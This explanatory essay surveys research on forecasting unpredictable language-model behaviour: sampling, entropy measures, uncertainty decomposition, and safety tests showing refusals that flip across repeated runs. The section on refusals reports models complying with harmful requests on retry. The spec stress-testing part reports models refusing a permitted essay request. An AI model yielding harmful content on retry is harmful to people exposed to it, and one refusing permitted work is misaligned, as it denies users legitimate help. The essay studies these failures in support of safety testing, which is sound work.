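# Detecting in advance which inputs make an AI model's behaviour hard to predict

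## What makes an input hard to predict

Some inputs make an AI model's behaviour much harder to predict than others. A chatbot may refuse a request one day and fulfil the identical request the next, or answer a question but decline it when the wording changes slightly. It may also respond the same way every time, but in a way its developers didn't expect. Researchers want to identify such inputs early so that developers can test the model more thoroughly on them or pass them to a person. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, though many of the ideas come from older research on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

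### From a prompt to a distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. It receives a prompt, which contains the user's words and any instructions the developer has placed before them. From the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling procedure then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the procedure draws a token that marks the end. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that producing the probabilities and choosing a token are separate steps, and that the choice has its own rules. Aboulalaâ compares the choice to throwing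 a dart at a line one unit long, on which each token occupies a stretch whose length equals its probability.

Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probability of each token before the model samples one. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's new probability is proportional to exp(z/T), which is the same as raising its original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose the model can open with only two tokens, "Sorry" with probability 0.6 and "Sure" with 0.4, and that the opening settles whether it refuses. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and at 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Sorry" approaches 1, so the same model given the same prompt refuses 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and practically always at a temperature near zero.

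Token probabilities multiply over the course of an answer. In Aboulalaâ's example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at each step, so the chance of following the most likely path for just seven tokens is 0.45⁷, or about 0.0037, which is fewer than one run in 250. Nobody can predict the exact text of a long answer this way, and few people need to. Some features of the text may stay the same from run to run, such as whether it is correct, whether it is a refusal, or which language it is in. The feature that someone wants to predict is the target property. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and found that those who wanted reliability did not mean identical wording. Features can also recur where one would expect variety. For example, language models asked to invent a fictional character produce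 the name "Elara Voss" surprisingly often.

A model is therefore best thought of as a map from inputs to output distributions. An output distribution is the set of probabilities that the model, under fixed settings, gives to all its possible answers to one input. Each run draws one answer from this distribution. Most interfaces show a single draw, and Reif and colleagues warn that people over-generalise from it.

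Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever they could set it, and still found only modest consistency. They attribute the variation that remains at zero to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load of other users on the server. Outsiders cannot set the temperature to zero for several recent models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its customers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message that permits only the default value of 1. Outsiders have to estimate such a model's output distribution from repeated runs, at whatever settings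 the company has chosen.

### Predictable to whom, and when

How hard an input is to predict depends on four things: the target property, the predictor, the information the predictor has, and when it must make its prediction. An input is predictable to the extent that the predictor can give accurate probabilities for the target property under these conditions. For example, a developer with records of a million conversations may foresee a refusal that surprises a new user, but have no idea how long the refusal will be.

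Part of what makes an input hard to predict doesn't depend on the predictor. When a model's outputs are sampled randomly, there is a limit to how accurate any predictor can be without knowing the random draws in advance. The remaining difficulty depends largely on the prediction method, and behaviour that looks patternless may no longer look that way once someone finds the right feature to measure.

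"In advance" can mean three different times. The earliest is before release, when the developer can run the model as often as the budget allows but does not know what users will type. The developer therefore has to make predictions for kinds of input, or for test inputs that may not resemble the real ones.

The next chance to predict comes after an input has arrived but before the model has answered. A predictor can then use the wording of the prompt and perhaps the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the spread of a model's possible answers from its activations before the first answer token. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) sets the same cut-off in its benchmark for assessors, which are separate predictors of how another model will do on each input. An assessor may use that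 model's activations but may not see any of its output.

The last moment is after one run and before any others, when someone has an answer and wants to know whether the model would give it again. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, studied this case with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran the model ten times on each prompt and, for each run, calculated the share of the other runs that reached the same final answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that share. When the copy was given only the prompt, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.348 with the actual shares (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering). When it was also given the reasoning and answer from one run, the correlation rose to 0.568.

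The comparison is slightly unfair to the earlier predictor, which sees only the prompt, because the target concerns one particular answer. But seeing the answer does not appear to explain the improvement, since the trained copy reached only 0.316 when given the prompt and the answer without the reasoning. The reasoning text of a single run seems to hold information about the other runs that Levy and colleagues could not extract from the prompt.

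### Four invented prompts

Suppose that a developer tries four prompts on a chatbot, a hundred runs each.

- The first asks for instructions to make a nerve agent. The chatbot refuses all hundred times, as the developer expected.
- The second asks how to open a locked door without the key. The chatbot refuses in fifty runs, and it has refused about half the time in every earlier batch.
- The third asks how to kill a program that has frozen. The chatbot refuses every time. When the developer writes "stop" in place of "kill", it answers every time.
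- The fourth asks, in English, for a recipe for a Polish soup. The chatbot always gives one, and always in Polish.

Only the locked-door prompt gets different behaviour from run to run, so a developer who tested each prompt by running it many times would find no problem with the other three. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. If p is instead the share of refusals, or the share of answers in Polish for the soup prompt, the locked-door prompt scores 0 and the other three score 1.

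The prompt about the frozen program shows sensitivity, meaning that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output distribution. Sensitivity appears only when someone rewords the request, so repeating the same prompt will never reveal it. A predictor given earlier test results for the exact wording can forecast the refusal with near certainty, but if it is given only the user's meaning, it can't tell whether the model will refuse, because that depends on the phrasing.

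Repeating or rewording the soup request may not reveal anything, because the chatbot might answer in Polish every time. The case is odd because the answer doesn't match what the developer expected, so the surprise depends as much on the predictor as on the chatbot. After a single run, the developer can predict the response to the soup request as well as the response to the nerve agent request.

Everyday language is most misleading about the locked-door prompt, which the model refuses about half the time. The prompt is as unpredictable as a coin toss if the target property is the outcome of one run, but very easy to predict if the target is the refusal rate. The developer can say with some confidence that the next thousand runs will contain about 500 refusals, give or take 16 (one standard deviation), and can plan for that. A developer whose chatbot is known to refuse a prompt half the time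 is arguably better placed than one whose chatbot complies with a dangerous prompt at a low rate that nobody has measured.

Engineers who write about reliability make similar distinctions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, separates consistency (whether the same task gives the same outcome again), robustness (how paraphrasing or a change of format affects the outcome) and predictability (whether the system is correct when it is confident). Rabanser and colleagues use the same three dimensions. In both, predictability concerns the system's own confidence, so it is narrower than the notion defined above. The soup example would count as a failure of predictability in this narrower sense only if the graders had checked the language of the answers.

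Real systems can also improve on one of the dimensions much more than on another. Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models from three companies, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The match between stated confidence and actual success improved noticeably over that period, while consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

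### Six cars with the same average

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, gives the fullest formal treatment of these ideas. They discuss predicting an output's validity, meaning any measurable outcome that matters, such as correctness or safety. To show why an average is not enough, they imagine six self-driving systems, A to F, that all have an expected validity of 62.5%. The trips differ in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is.

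The winding of the road explains nearly all of car A's results, and a simple S-shaped (logistic) curve on that feature alone predicts them well. The same is true of fog for car B. Predicting the results of cars C and D requires both features. No simple rule on these features works for cars E and F, though a more complicated pattern may exist. A passenger who knows this can take car A on straight roads and drive the mountain pass themselves. With car F, the passenger knows little beyond the 62.5% figure. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, the more predictable system is preferable.

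In its simplest version, their definition of unpredictability is

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ].

Here i is the input, s the system, u the user, V the validity to be predicted and v the value that actually occurs. The predictor p̂ gives probabilities for V, and S is a penalty that grows as those probabilities get worse. E is the average over the inputs that come up. F_b is the family of predictors that someone can build within a budget b, which may limit data, computing power or the number of features. Unpredictability, Q, is the penalty that remains with the best predictor in the family. If the family contains only logistic curves on one feature, Q is low for car A and higher for car C. If the predictors can use two features, Q falls for car C but stays about as high for cars E and F. A more general version adds the history of past interactions and how far ahead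 the prediction is made.

If the input fully determines validity, and the family includes every function that a computer could calculate, Q is zero, though finding the right function may be infeasible in practice. If the outcome is random even given everything the predictor could know, some penalty remains however good the predictor is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads, and under a squared penalty its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.25 per run for the locked door, which is the highest average penalty on a yes-or-no outcome for a forecaster who knows the true odds.

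Q is an average over a whole population of inputs, which makes it poorly suited to finding individual troublesome ones. If one prompt in ten thousand behaves like the Polish soup example, and the predictor is confidently wrong about it, that prompt adds at most 0.0001 to the average squared penalty. A system can therefore have a very low Q even though the best predictor fails completely on some inputs. Finding those inputs requires looking at the penalty for each input separately.

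A low Q does not mean that a model is good, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues therefore want developers to weigh predictability against validity. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not rank assessors by the accuracy of their forecasts alone, because the top-ranked assessor would then be the one paired with such a model.

### The objection from novelty

People use generative models partly to get things they could not have written or foreseen themselves, and asking for predictability seems to mean asking for less of that. Reif and colleagues interviewed several researchers who used language models to produce synthetic data and considered uniform output a serious fault. Other researchers they interviewed worked on tools for fiction and wanted a range of possible plots.

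*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that one can predict whether an output will be valid without predicting the output itself. A client who commissions a marketing speech from a model may want something original, even startling, but needs to know beforehand whether it will follow the outline, avoid giving offence and help to sell the product. One can also try to forecast variety, such as how many distinct plots a model will produce in a hundred runs, because it is a property of the model's output distribution.

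This answers most of the objection, I think it is fair to say, where the valued property is one that somebody can check.

The reply is weaker when outcomes are slow to appear. It may take months to find out whether a speech helps to sell a product, and until then a predictor has little to learn from. The reply also assumes that someone has already named the relevant properties. In the soup example, nobody had listed the language of the answer as a property to predict, and no forecast of correctness or safety would have covered it.

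### How to score a predictor

Suppose three predictors, X, Y and Z, each give a probability that a chatbot will refuse each of five prompts. The chatbot then refuses three of the prompts.

| Prompt | Does the chatbot refuse? | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 3 | no | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 4 | yes | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 5 | no | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
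| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a predictor ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case, here a refusal, gets a higher forecast than a random negative one. Three refusals and two answers make six pairs. X ranks the refusal higher in every pair except prompts 3 and 4, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Y's forecasts are X's divided by ten, so the order and the AUROC are the same. Z gives every prompt the same forecast, so every pair is a tie. Each tie counts as half, which gives Z an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

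A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 60%, the event happens about 60% of the time. Z is perfectly calibrated on these five prompts but doesn't distinguish between them. Y is badly calibrated, with forecasts that average about 5% for something that happened 60% of the time. Five cases are far too few to judge calibration reliably, however. Whether calibration or correct ranking matters more depends on the use. An operator who sends the riskiest 5% of prompts to a human reviewer only needs to rank them correctly, but blocking every prompt with more than a 1% chance of a harmful answer requires calibrated probabilities.

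Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the newer models were better calibrated, but their confidence ratings were no better at separating successes from failures, and the ratings from some of the most recent models were worse at this.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. X does best in the table, and Y does worse than the uninformative Z. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. For the biased coin, forecasting the true probability of 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while forecasting 1 gives 0.30 and forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25.

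The scale of the Brier score depends on how common the event is. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, a predictor that always states the overall rate q scores q(1 − q). For a behaviour that occurs on 1% of prompts, that is 0.0099, far better than anything in the table, even though the predictor has not identified any of the prompts that cause the behaviour. A low Brier score for a rare behaviour is therefore hard to interpret without the constant forecast's score for comparison. Pacchiardi and colleagues also use Winkler's score, a corrected version on which stating the overall rate earns 0 and perfect prediction earns 1.

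All of this assumes a yes-or-no outcome. When the target is a rate, such as the share of runs in which a model refuses, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the forecasts and the true rates separately and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If four prompts have true refusal rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and a predictor gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, only the middle two are in the wrong order and the correlation is 0.8. Like AUROC, it ignores the size of the numbers. The 0.568 that Levy and colleagues obtained after one run therefore means that their predictor tended to rank less repeatable answers below more repeatable ones, not that an answer with a forecast of 0.9 will come back in nine runs out of ten.

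## Variation between runs and disagreement between models

The most direct way to find out whether a model's behaviour varies on an input is to run the model several times and compare the answers. For a yes-or-no property such as refusal, the share of runs that refuse describes the variation completely. An open question can get many different answers, and researchers usually summarise their spread in one number, the entropy.

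### Entropy over answers

If a model gives answer k with probability p_k, the entropy of its answers is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

The quantity −ln p_k measures surprise, since it grows as an answer becomes less likely, and entropy is the average surprise over many runs. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, ln K, if all K answers are equally likely. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The locked-door prompt, which the chatbot refuses half the time, has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the two outcomes. The nerve agent prompt has an entropy of zero.

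Entropy over exact texts can be misleading because one answer can be worded in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three texts is 0.94 nats. If the first two count as one answer with probability 0.9, the entropy drops to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call this entropy over meanings the semantic entropy.

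The procedure samples several answers to a question, compares them in pairs, and groups two answers together if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model does the comparisons, and it was right for 92.7% and 95.5% of the answers that the researchers checked by hand on two sets of questions. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a group gives the probability of their shared meaning.

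Someone who can't see the model's probabilities can count answers instead. Suppose that ten runs fall into three meanings, with six, three and one runs each. The semantic entropy is then

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

If the ten answers all had different wording, the entropy over exact texts would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Counting tends to give too low a figure when there are few runs, because rare meanings may not appear. A meaning with a 5% chance of appearing in each run is missing from all ten about 60% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) therefore estimates the number of distinct meanings.

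### How well it works

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the measure to look for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random draws. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and tested whether semantic entropy predicted that the model's answer was wrong. The average AUROC over 30 combinations of models and tasks was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

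These results depend on how the software groups answers by meaning. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the software counted two meanings and reported a high entropy, though most people would say the answers agree. Such partial matches are more common among longer answers. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) replaced the all-or-nothing groups with a degree of similarity between each pair of answers, and this predicted errors better than semantic entropy in question answering, summarisation and translation.

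Other measures of uncertainty often pick out different inputs. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took the 10% of questions in one test set that each of three methods rated most uncertain for the same model. The lists from semantic entropy and a method based on a graph of similar answers had about 24% of their questions in common, calculated from the reported Jaccard similarity of 0.134 (the number of shared questions divided by the number in either list). The lists from semantic entropy and the model's rating of its own answers had about 15% in common. Two random lists would share about 10%.

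Variation between runs also depends on the sampling settings. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a very small model that answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, which is a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. The paper presents this as evidence that token probabilities hide the model's uncertainty. But the two figures probably come from different sampling settings, because a model that gave "D" a probability above 0.999 would almost never produce four different answers in five runs.

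Chen and colleagues also make the more basic objection that all these methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, which researchers then treat as a sign of whether the answers are correct. The objection is sound when the goal is to predict correctness, but it doesn't apply when the goal is to predict whether the next run will differ from the last, because agreement between runs is then what researchers want to measure.

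### Uncertainty in the question and in the model

A model's answers can vary because the question allows several or because the model doesn't know the right one. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin, but "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several plausible answers, so even a well-informed model may give a different one each time. Better training could reduce uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), but it would not remove uncertainty that comes from the question itself (aleatoric uncertainty).

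The cause of variation in a model's answers affects what a developer should do about it. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Don't You Know?* that a system should look up the facts or decline to answer when it lacks knowledge, offer several answers when several are valid, and ask the user what they meant when the question is ambiguous.

The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to put the same question to several independently trained models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the standard formula. If p_m is the output distribution of model m, and p̄ is the average over M models, then

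H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The next term is the expected entropy, the average of the models' own entropies, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much one would learn about the answer from knowing which model gave it, and stands for epistemic uncertainty.

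Suppose that two models answer a yes-or-no question:

| | Chance of "yes", model 1 | Chance of "yes", model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both evenly split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Leaning opposite ways | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Certain of opposite answers | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The pooled answers are half "yes" and half "no" in every row, so the total entropy is always 0.69 nats. Sampling one model repeatedly captures all of this variation if each model answers "yes" half the time, but none of it if one model always answers "yes" and the other always answers "no".

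### Objections to the split

Few organisations can afford to train several large language models just to compare them, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information for models of that size. Many researchers therefore use one model and vary the prompt, but they disagree about which part of the resulting variation in answers is aleatoric and which is epistemic. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that adds different clarifications to a question and counts the variation between clarifications as aleatoric. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) does the same, and counts the variation that remains within each clarification as epistemic. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses paraphrases and reverses the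 labels, counting variation between paraphrases as epistemic and variation within each paraphrase as aleatoric.

Suppose the chatbot always answers the locked-door question if the user adds that the door is their own, and always refuses if the user says it belongs to a neighbour. Each version has an entropy of zero, so all 0.69 nats come from the difference between the versions. This uncertainty is aleatoric if the additions count as clarifications, but epistemic if a researcher treats the two versions as paraphrases. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls this two-way split too crude for language models. Even *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), which relies on mutual information, says that the two kinds often can't be cleanly separated.

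*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also raises a mathematical objection, which is that mutual information violates several reasonable requirements. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance. A large group of models whose chances of "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1 is about as ignorant as a group can be, yet its mutual information is only 0.19 nats, against 0.69 for two models that are certain of opposite answers. The paper instead uses the variance of the models' probabilities, but in this example the variance is also lower for the evenly spread group (0.08 against 0.25).

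Tomov and colleagues, whose criticism is the most damaging, define epistemic uncertainty as the mismatch between the true distribution of answers, p\*, and the model's distribution, p. They measure this mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p\*_k ln(p\*_k / p_k), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a question has one right answer, the divergence reduces to −ln p(right answer). A model that spreads its answers widely can't give the right one a high probability, so high entropy guarantees a large mismatch. For instance, if the model gives no answer a probability above 0.5, the mismatch is at least 0.69 nats.

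The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. For example, Tomov and colleagues put the true distribution of answers to a request to name a princess in the film *Frozen* at 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that splits its answers evenly between the two names has a mismatch of only 0.06 nats, but the same split would have a mismatch of 0.69 nats if Elsa were the only right answer. The model's output distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only this distribution can tell them apart. Tomov and colleagues prove this in general. Using a group of models doesn't solve the problem. Two models that are certain of opposite answers have the highest possible mutual information, yet their average is exactly right if both answers are equally good.

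To test this, they collected about 3,000 questions with several answers and estimated p\* by counting how often Wikipedia states each answer. They then checked how well different measures ranked the questions by mismatch, using a score that works like AUROC. On ordinary trivia questions with one answer, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 across six models, and mutual information scored 0.85 to 0.87 across three models. On the questions with several answers, semantic entropy fell to 0.52 to 0.67 and mutual information to 0.50 to 0.60.

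Wikipedia counts are a demanding standard, however. One of the questions asks for a component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen). A model that always answers "oxygen" scores badly on this measure, but the person who asked gets a correct answer every time. Goloburda and colleagues counted any valid answer as correct, which is closer to what users want. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, one with a single answer, one with several valid answers and one missing a detail needed to answer it. No method was best throughout. On the questions with several valid answers, simple measures based on token probabilities could beat measures of agreement between runs, because agreement can't distinguish a variety of right answers from a variety of wrong ones. On a mixture of all three kinds, measures of agreement often did best, so they are still useful when the kind of question isn't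 known in advance.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined uncertainty scores with a signal of how ambiguous the question was. This improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on trivia questions. Training the predictor required questions labelled for ambiguity. That fits the proof by Tomov and colleagues, since the labels supply information that the output distribution lacks.

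### Refusals that change from run to run

A model can refuse a harmful request, partly help or comply, and a developer mainly wants to know how often each happens, whatever the cause. Yet many safety tests send each request only once. To study how much such tests miss, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the 70,080 responses into the three outcomes.

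The label changed at least once in the 20 runs, which Larsen calls a flip, for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Within a single temperature, an average of 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Stability varied by topic. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the most common label accounted for only 57% of responses on average, against 99% for requests about self-harm. Simple features of the wording, such as length and the presence of words like "bomb", predicted which requests were unstable with an AUROC of 0.73.

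Some of the flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response all five times to 154 of the requests, but the judge's labels still differed for nine of them. The choice of labels has a larger effect. Counting partial help as refusal lowers the average flip rate across the models from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the flipping requests only moved between refusal and partial help.

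A flip rate also depends on the number of runs. A request with a 5% chance of compliance will flip in about 23% of batches of five runs, but in 64% of batches of twenty. So two studies that use different numbers of runs can report very different flip rates for the same model.

Larsen also asked how many runs a test needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority label of all 20 runs for 92.5% of requests, three runs for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. But the majority label is a poor standard for dangerous requests. If a model complies in two runs out of 20, the majority label is refusal, but a user who keeps trying will probably get an answer before long. Larsen found that the model complied at least once in 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total. For half of these, a user would need no more than two attempts on average to get an answer.

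Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used fewer prompts and more runs. The study covered four models and about 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk, with 100 runs of each prompt at temperature 0. All four models had looked fairly safe when tested with three runs per prompt, but every one of them had more prompts with at least one failure when tested with more runs. The failure rates of two of the models show how much depends on the target property:

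| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content or failure to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma fails about four times as often as GPT-OSS on the narrowest definition, eleven times on the middle one and two and a half times on the widest.

Raising the temperature to 0.8 barely changed the failure rates of three of Broadwater's models, but GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% to 3%. These results can be consistent with Larsen's, because the average failure rate can stay the same while more individual requests flip. A higher temperature makes a model more likely to answer requests it usually refuses and to refuse requests it usually answers.

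Broadwater estimates how many incidents a company will face by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries, which gives 5,361 harmful responses for Gemma at 100,000 queries. Only the margin of error around this count requires independent runs, although Broadwater says the count itself does. The assumption that users' requests will resemble the 90 test prompts is more doubtful. A test of this size is also likely to miss failures much rarer than one in a hundred runs, which have to be estimated by other methods.

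### Disagreement between models

Comparing existing models avoids the expense of training several for the purpose. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to find gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

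They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers ended up with over 300,000 varied scenarios. For each scenario, a model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) for both values, and then placed all twelve responses on the scales. If r_i^v is the score of model i on value v, the disagreement score is

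D = max over the two values v of the standard deviation of r_1^v, …, r_12^v.

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for high disagreement at a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result when half of the models score 2 on a value and the other half score 5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five under test, judged each response by vote. All five models violated the specification, or came close enough for the judges to call the case ambiguous, in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios. Where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other, the figure was 5.1%. In a separate comparison of scenarios grouped by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the figure rose from 0.7% in the group with the least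 disagreement to 9.7% in the group with the most.

When five models respond to the same input in very different ways, at least one of them should find an acceptable response if the rules are clear and allow one. If all five fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction to assume good intentions sometimes conflicts with the safety rules, so a model that helps breaks the safety rules and one that refuses breaks the instruction.

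The three judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses and o3 flagged 35.5%. If one judge's flag is enough to count a response as a violation, the share of joint violations in the group with the highest disagreement is 49.4% instead of 9.7%. The finding that joint violations rise with disagreement is therefore more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

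The disagreement score can be high even if every model is perfectly predictable, because twelve models could each give the same response every time but differ from one another. Each model contributed only one response per scenario, so the score can't distinguish this case from one in which every model varies between runs. Telling the two apart would require running each model repeatedly, as is done to calculate mutual information. Zhang and colleagues' method is better suited to finding ambiguous rules, which a developer can rewrite before training the next model.

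Models can also agree with one another while violating their specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the specification, they should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, so Zhang and colleagues count the refusals as violations.

### The same wrong answer every time

If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the answer were right. More runs that repeat the error only make the answer look more reliable. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with systematic errors, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example of a question that a model answered wrongly in the same way five times.

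Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured how often models give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in repeated runs, then added irrelevant text, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then got some of the questions wrong. The researchers scored its certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion.

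Rewording the prompt can expose these errors, because the model answers the original question correctly. Simhi and colleagues left out cases where a model is certain of a wrong answer that it has effectively learned as true. Repeating or rewording the prompt may not expose those errors.

Newer models can also be consistent and wrong. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered survey questions about vaccines, given facts such as their age and party. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost the same predictions in ten runs, with a consistency score of 0.97 out of 1 on whether vaccines are safe. It predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. Its average error was 0.97 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for a simple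 statistical model given the same information. GPT-5.4-mini was much less consistent, at 0.60, but had a smaller average error than Claude.

Comparing several models can catch an error that only one of them makes, so *Uncovering Confident Failures* adds a measure of disagreement between models of similar size. But models trained on similar text can learn the same misconception, and if they all repeat it, the total entropy and the mutual information are both zero. Detecting the error then requires information beyond the models' answers, such as a set of questions with known answers. Chen and colleagues recommend training predictors on examples that people have already marked as right or wrong.

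## Decision boundaries and sensitivity to wording

Running a prompt many times shows how much the answers to that exact wording vary, but not how close the prompt is to one that would get a different answer. The chatbot in the earlier example refuses to help "kill" a frozen program but will help "stop" it. The two requests lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which a model is evenly balanced between two outcomes. Classifier researchers have long used the distance from an input to the nearest boundary to measure how much the input can change before the outcome switches.

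### Distance in a classifier

The simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks one class if the total, w·x + b, is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where the total is zero, and its distance from x is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

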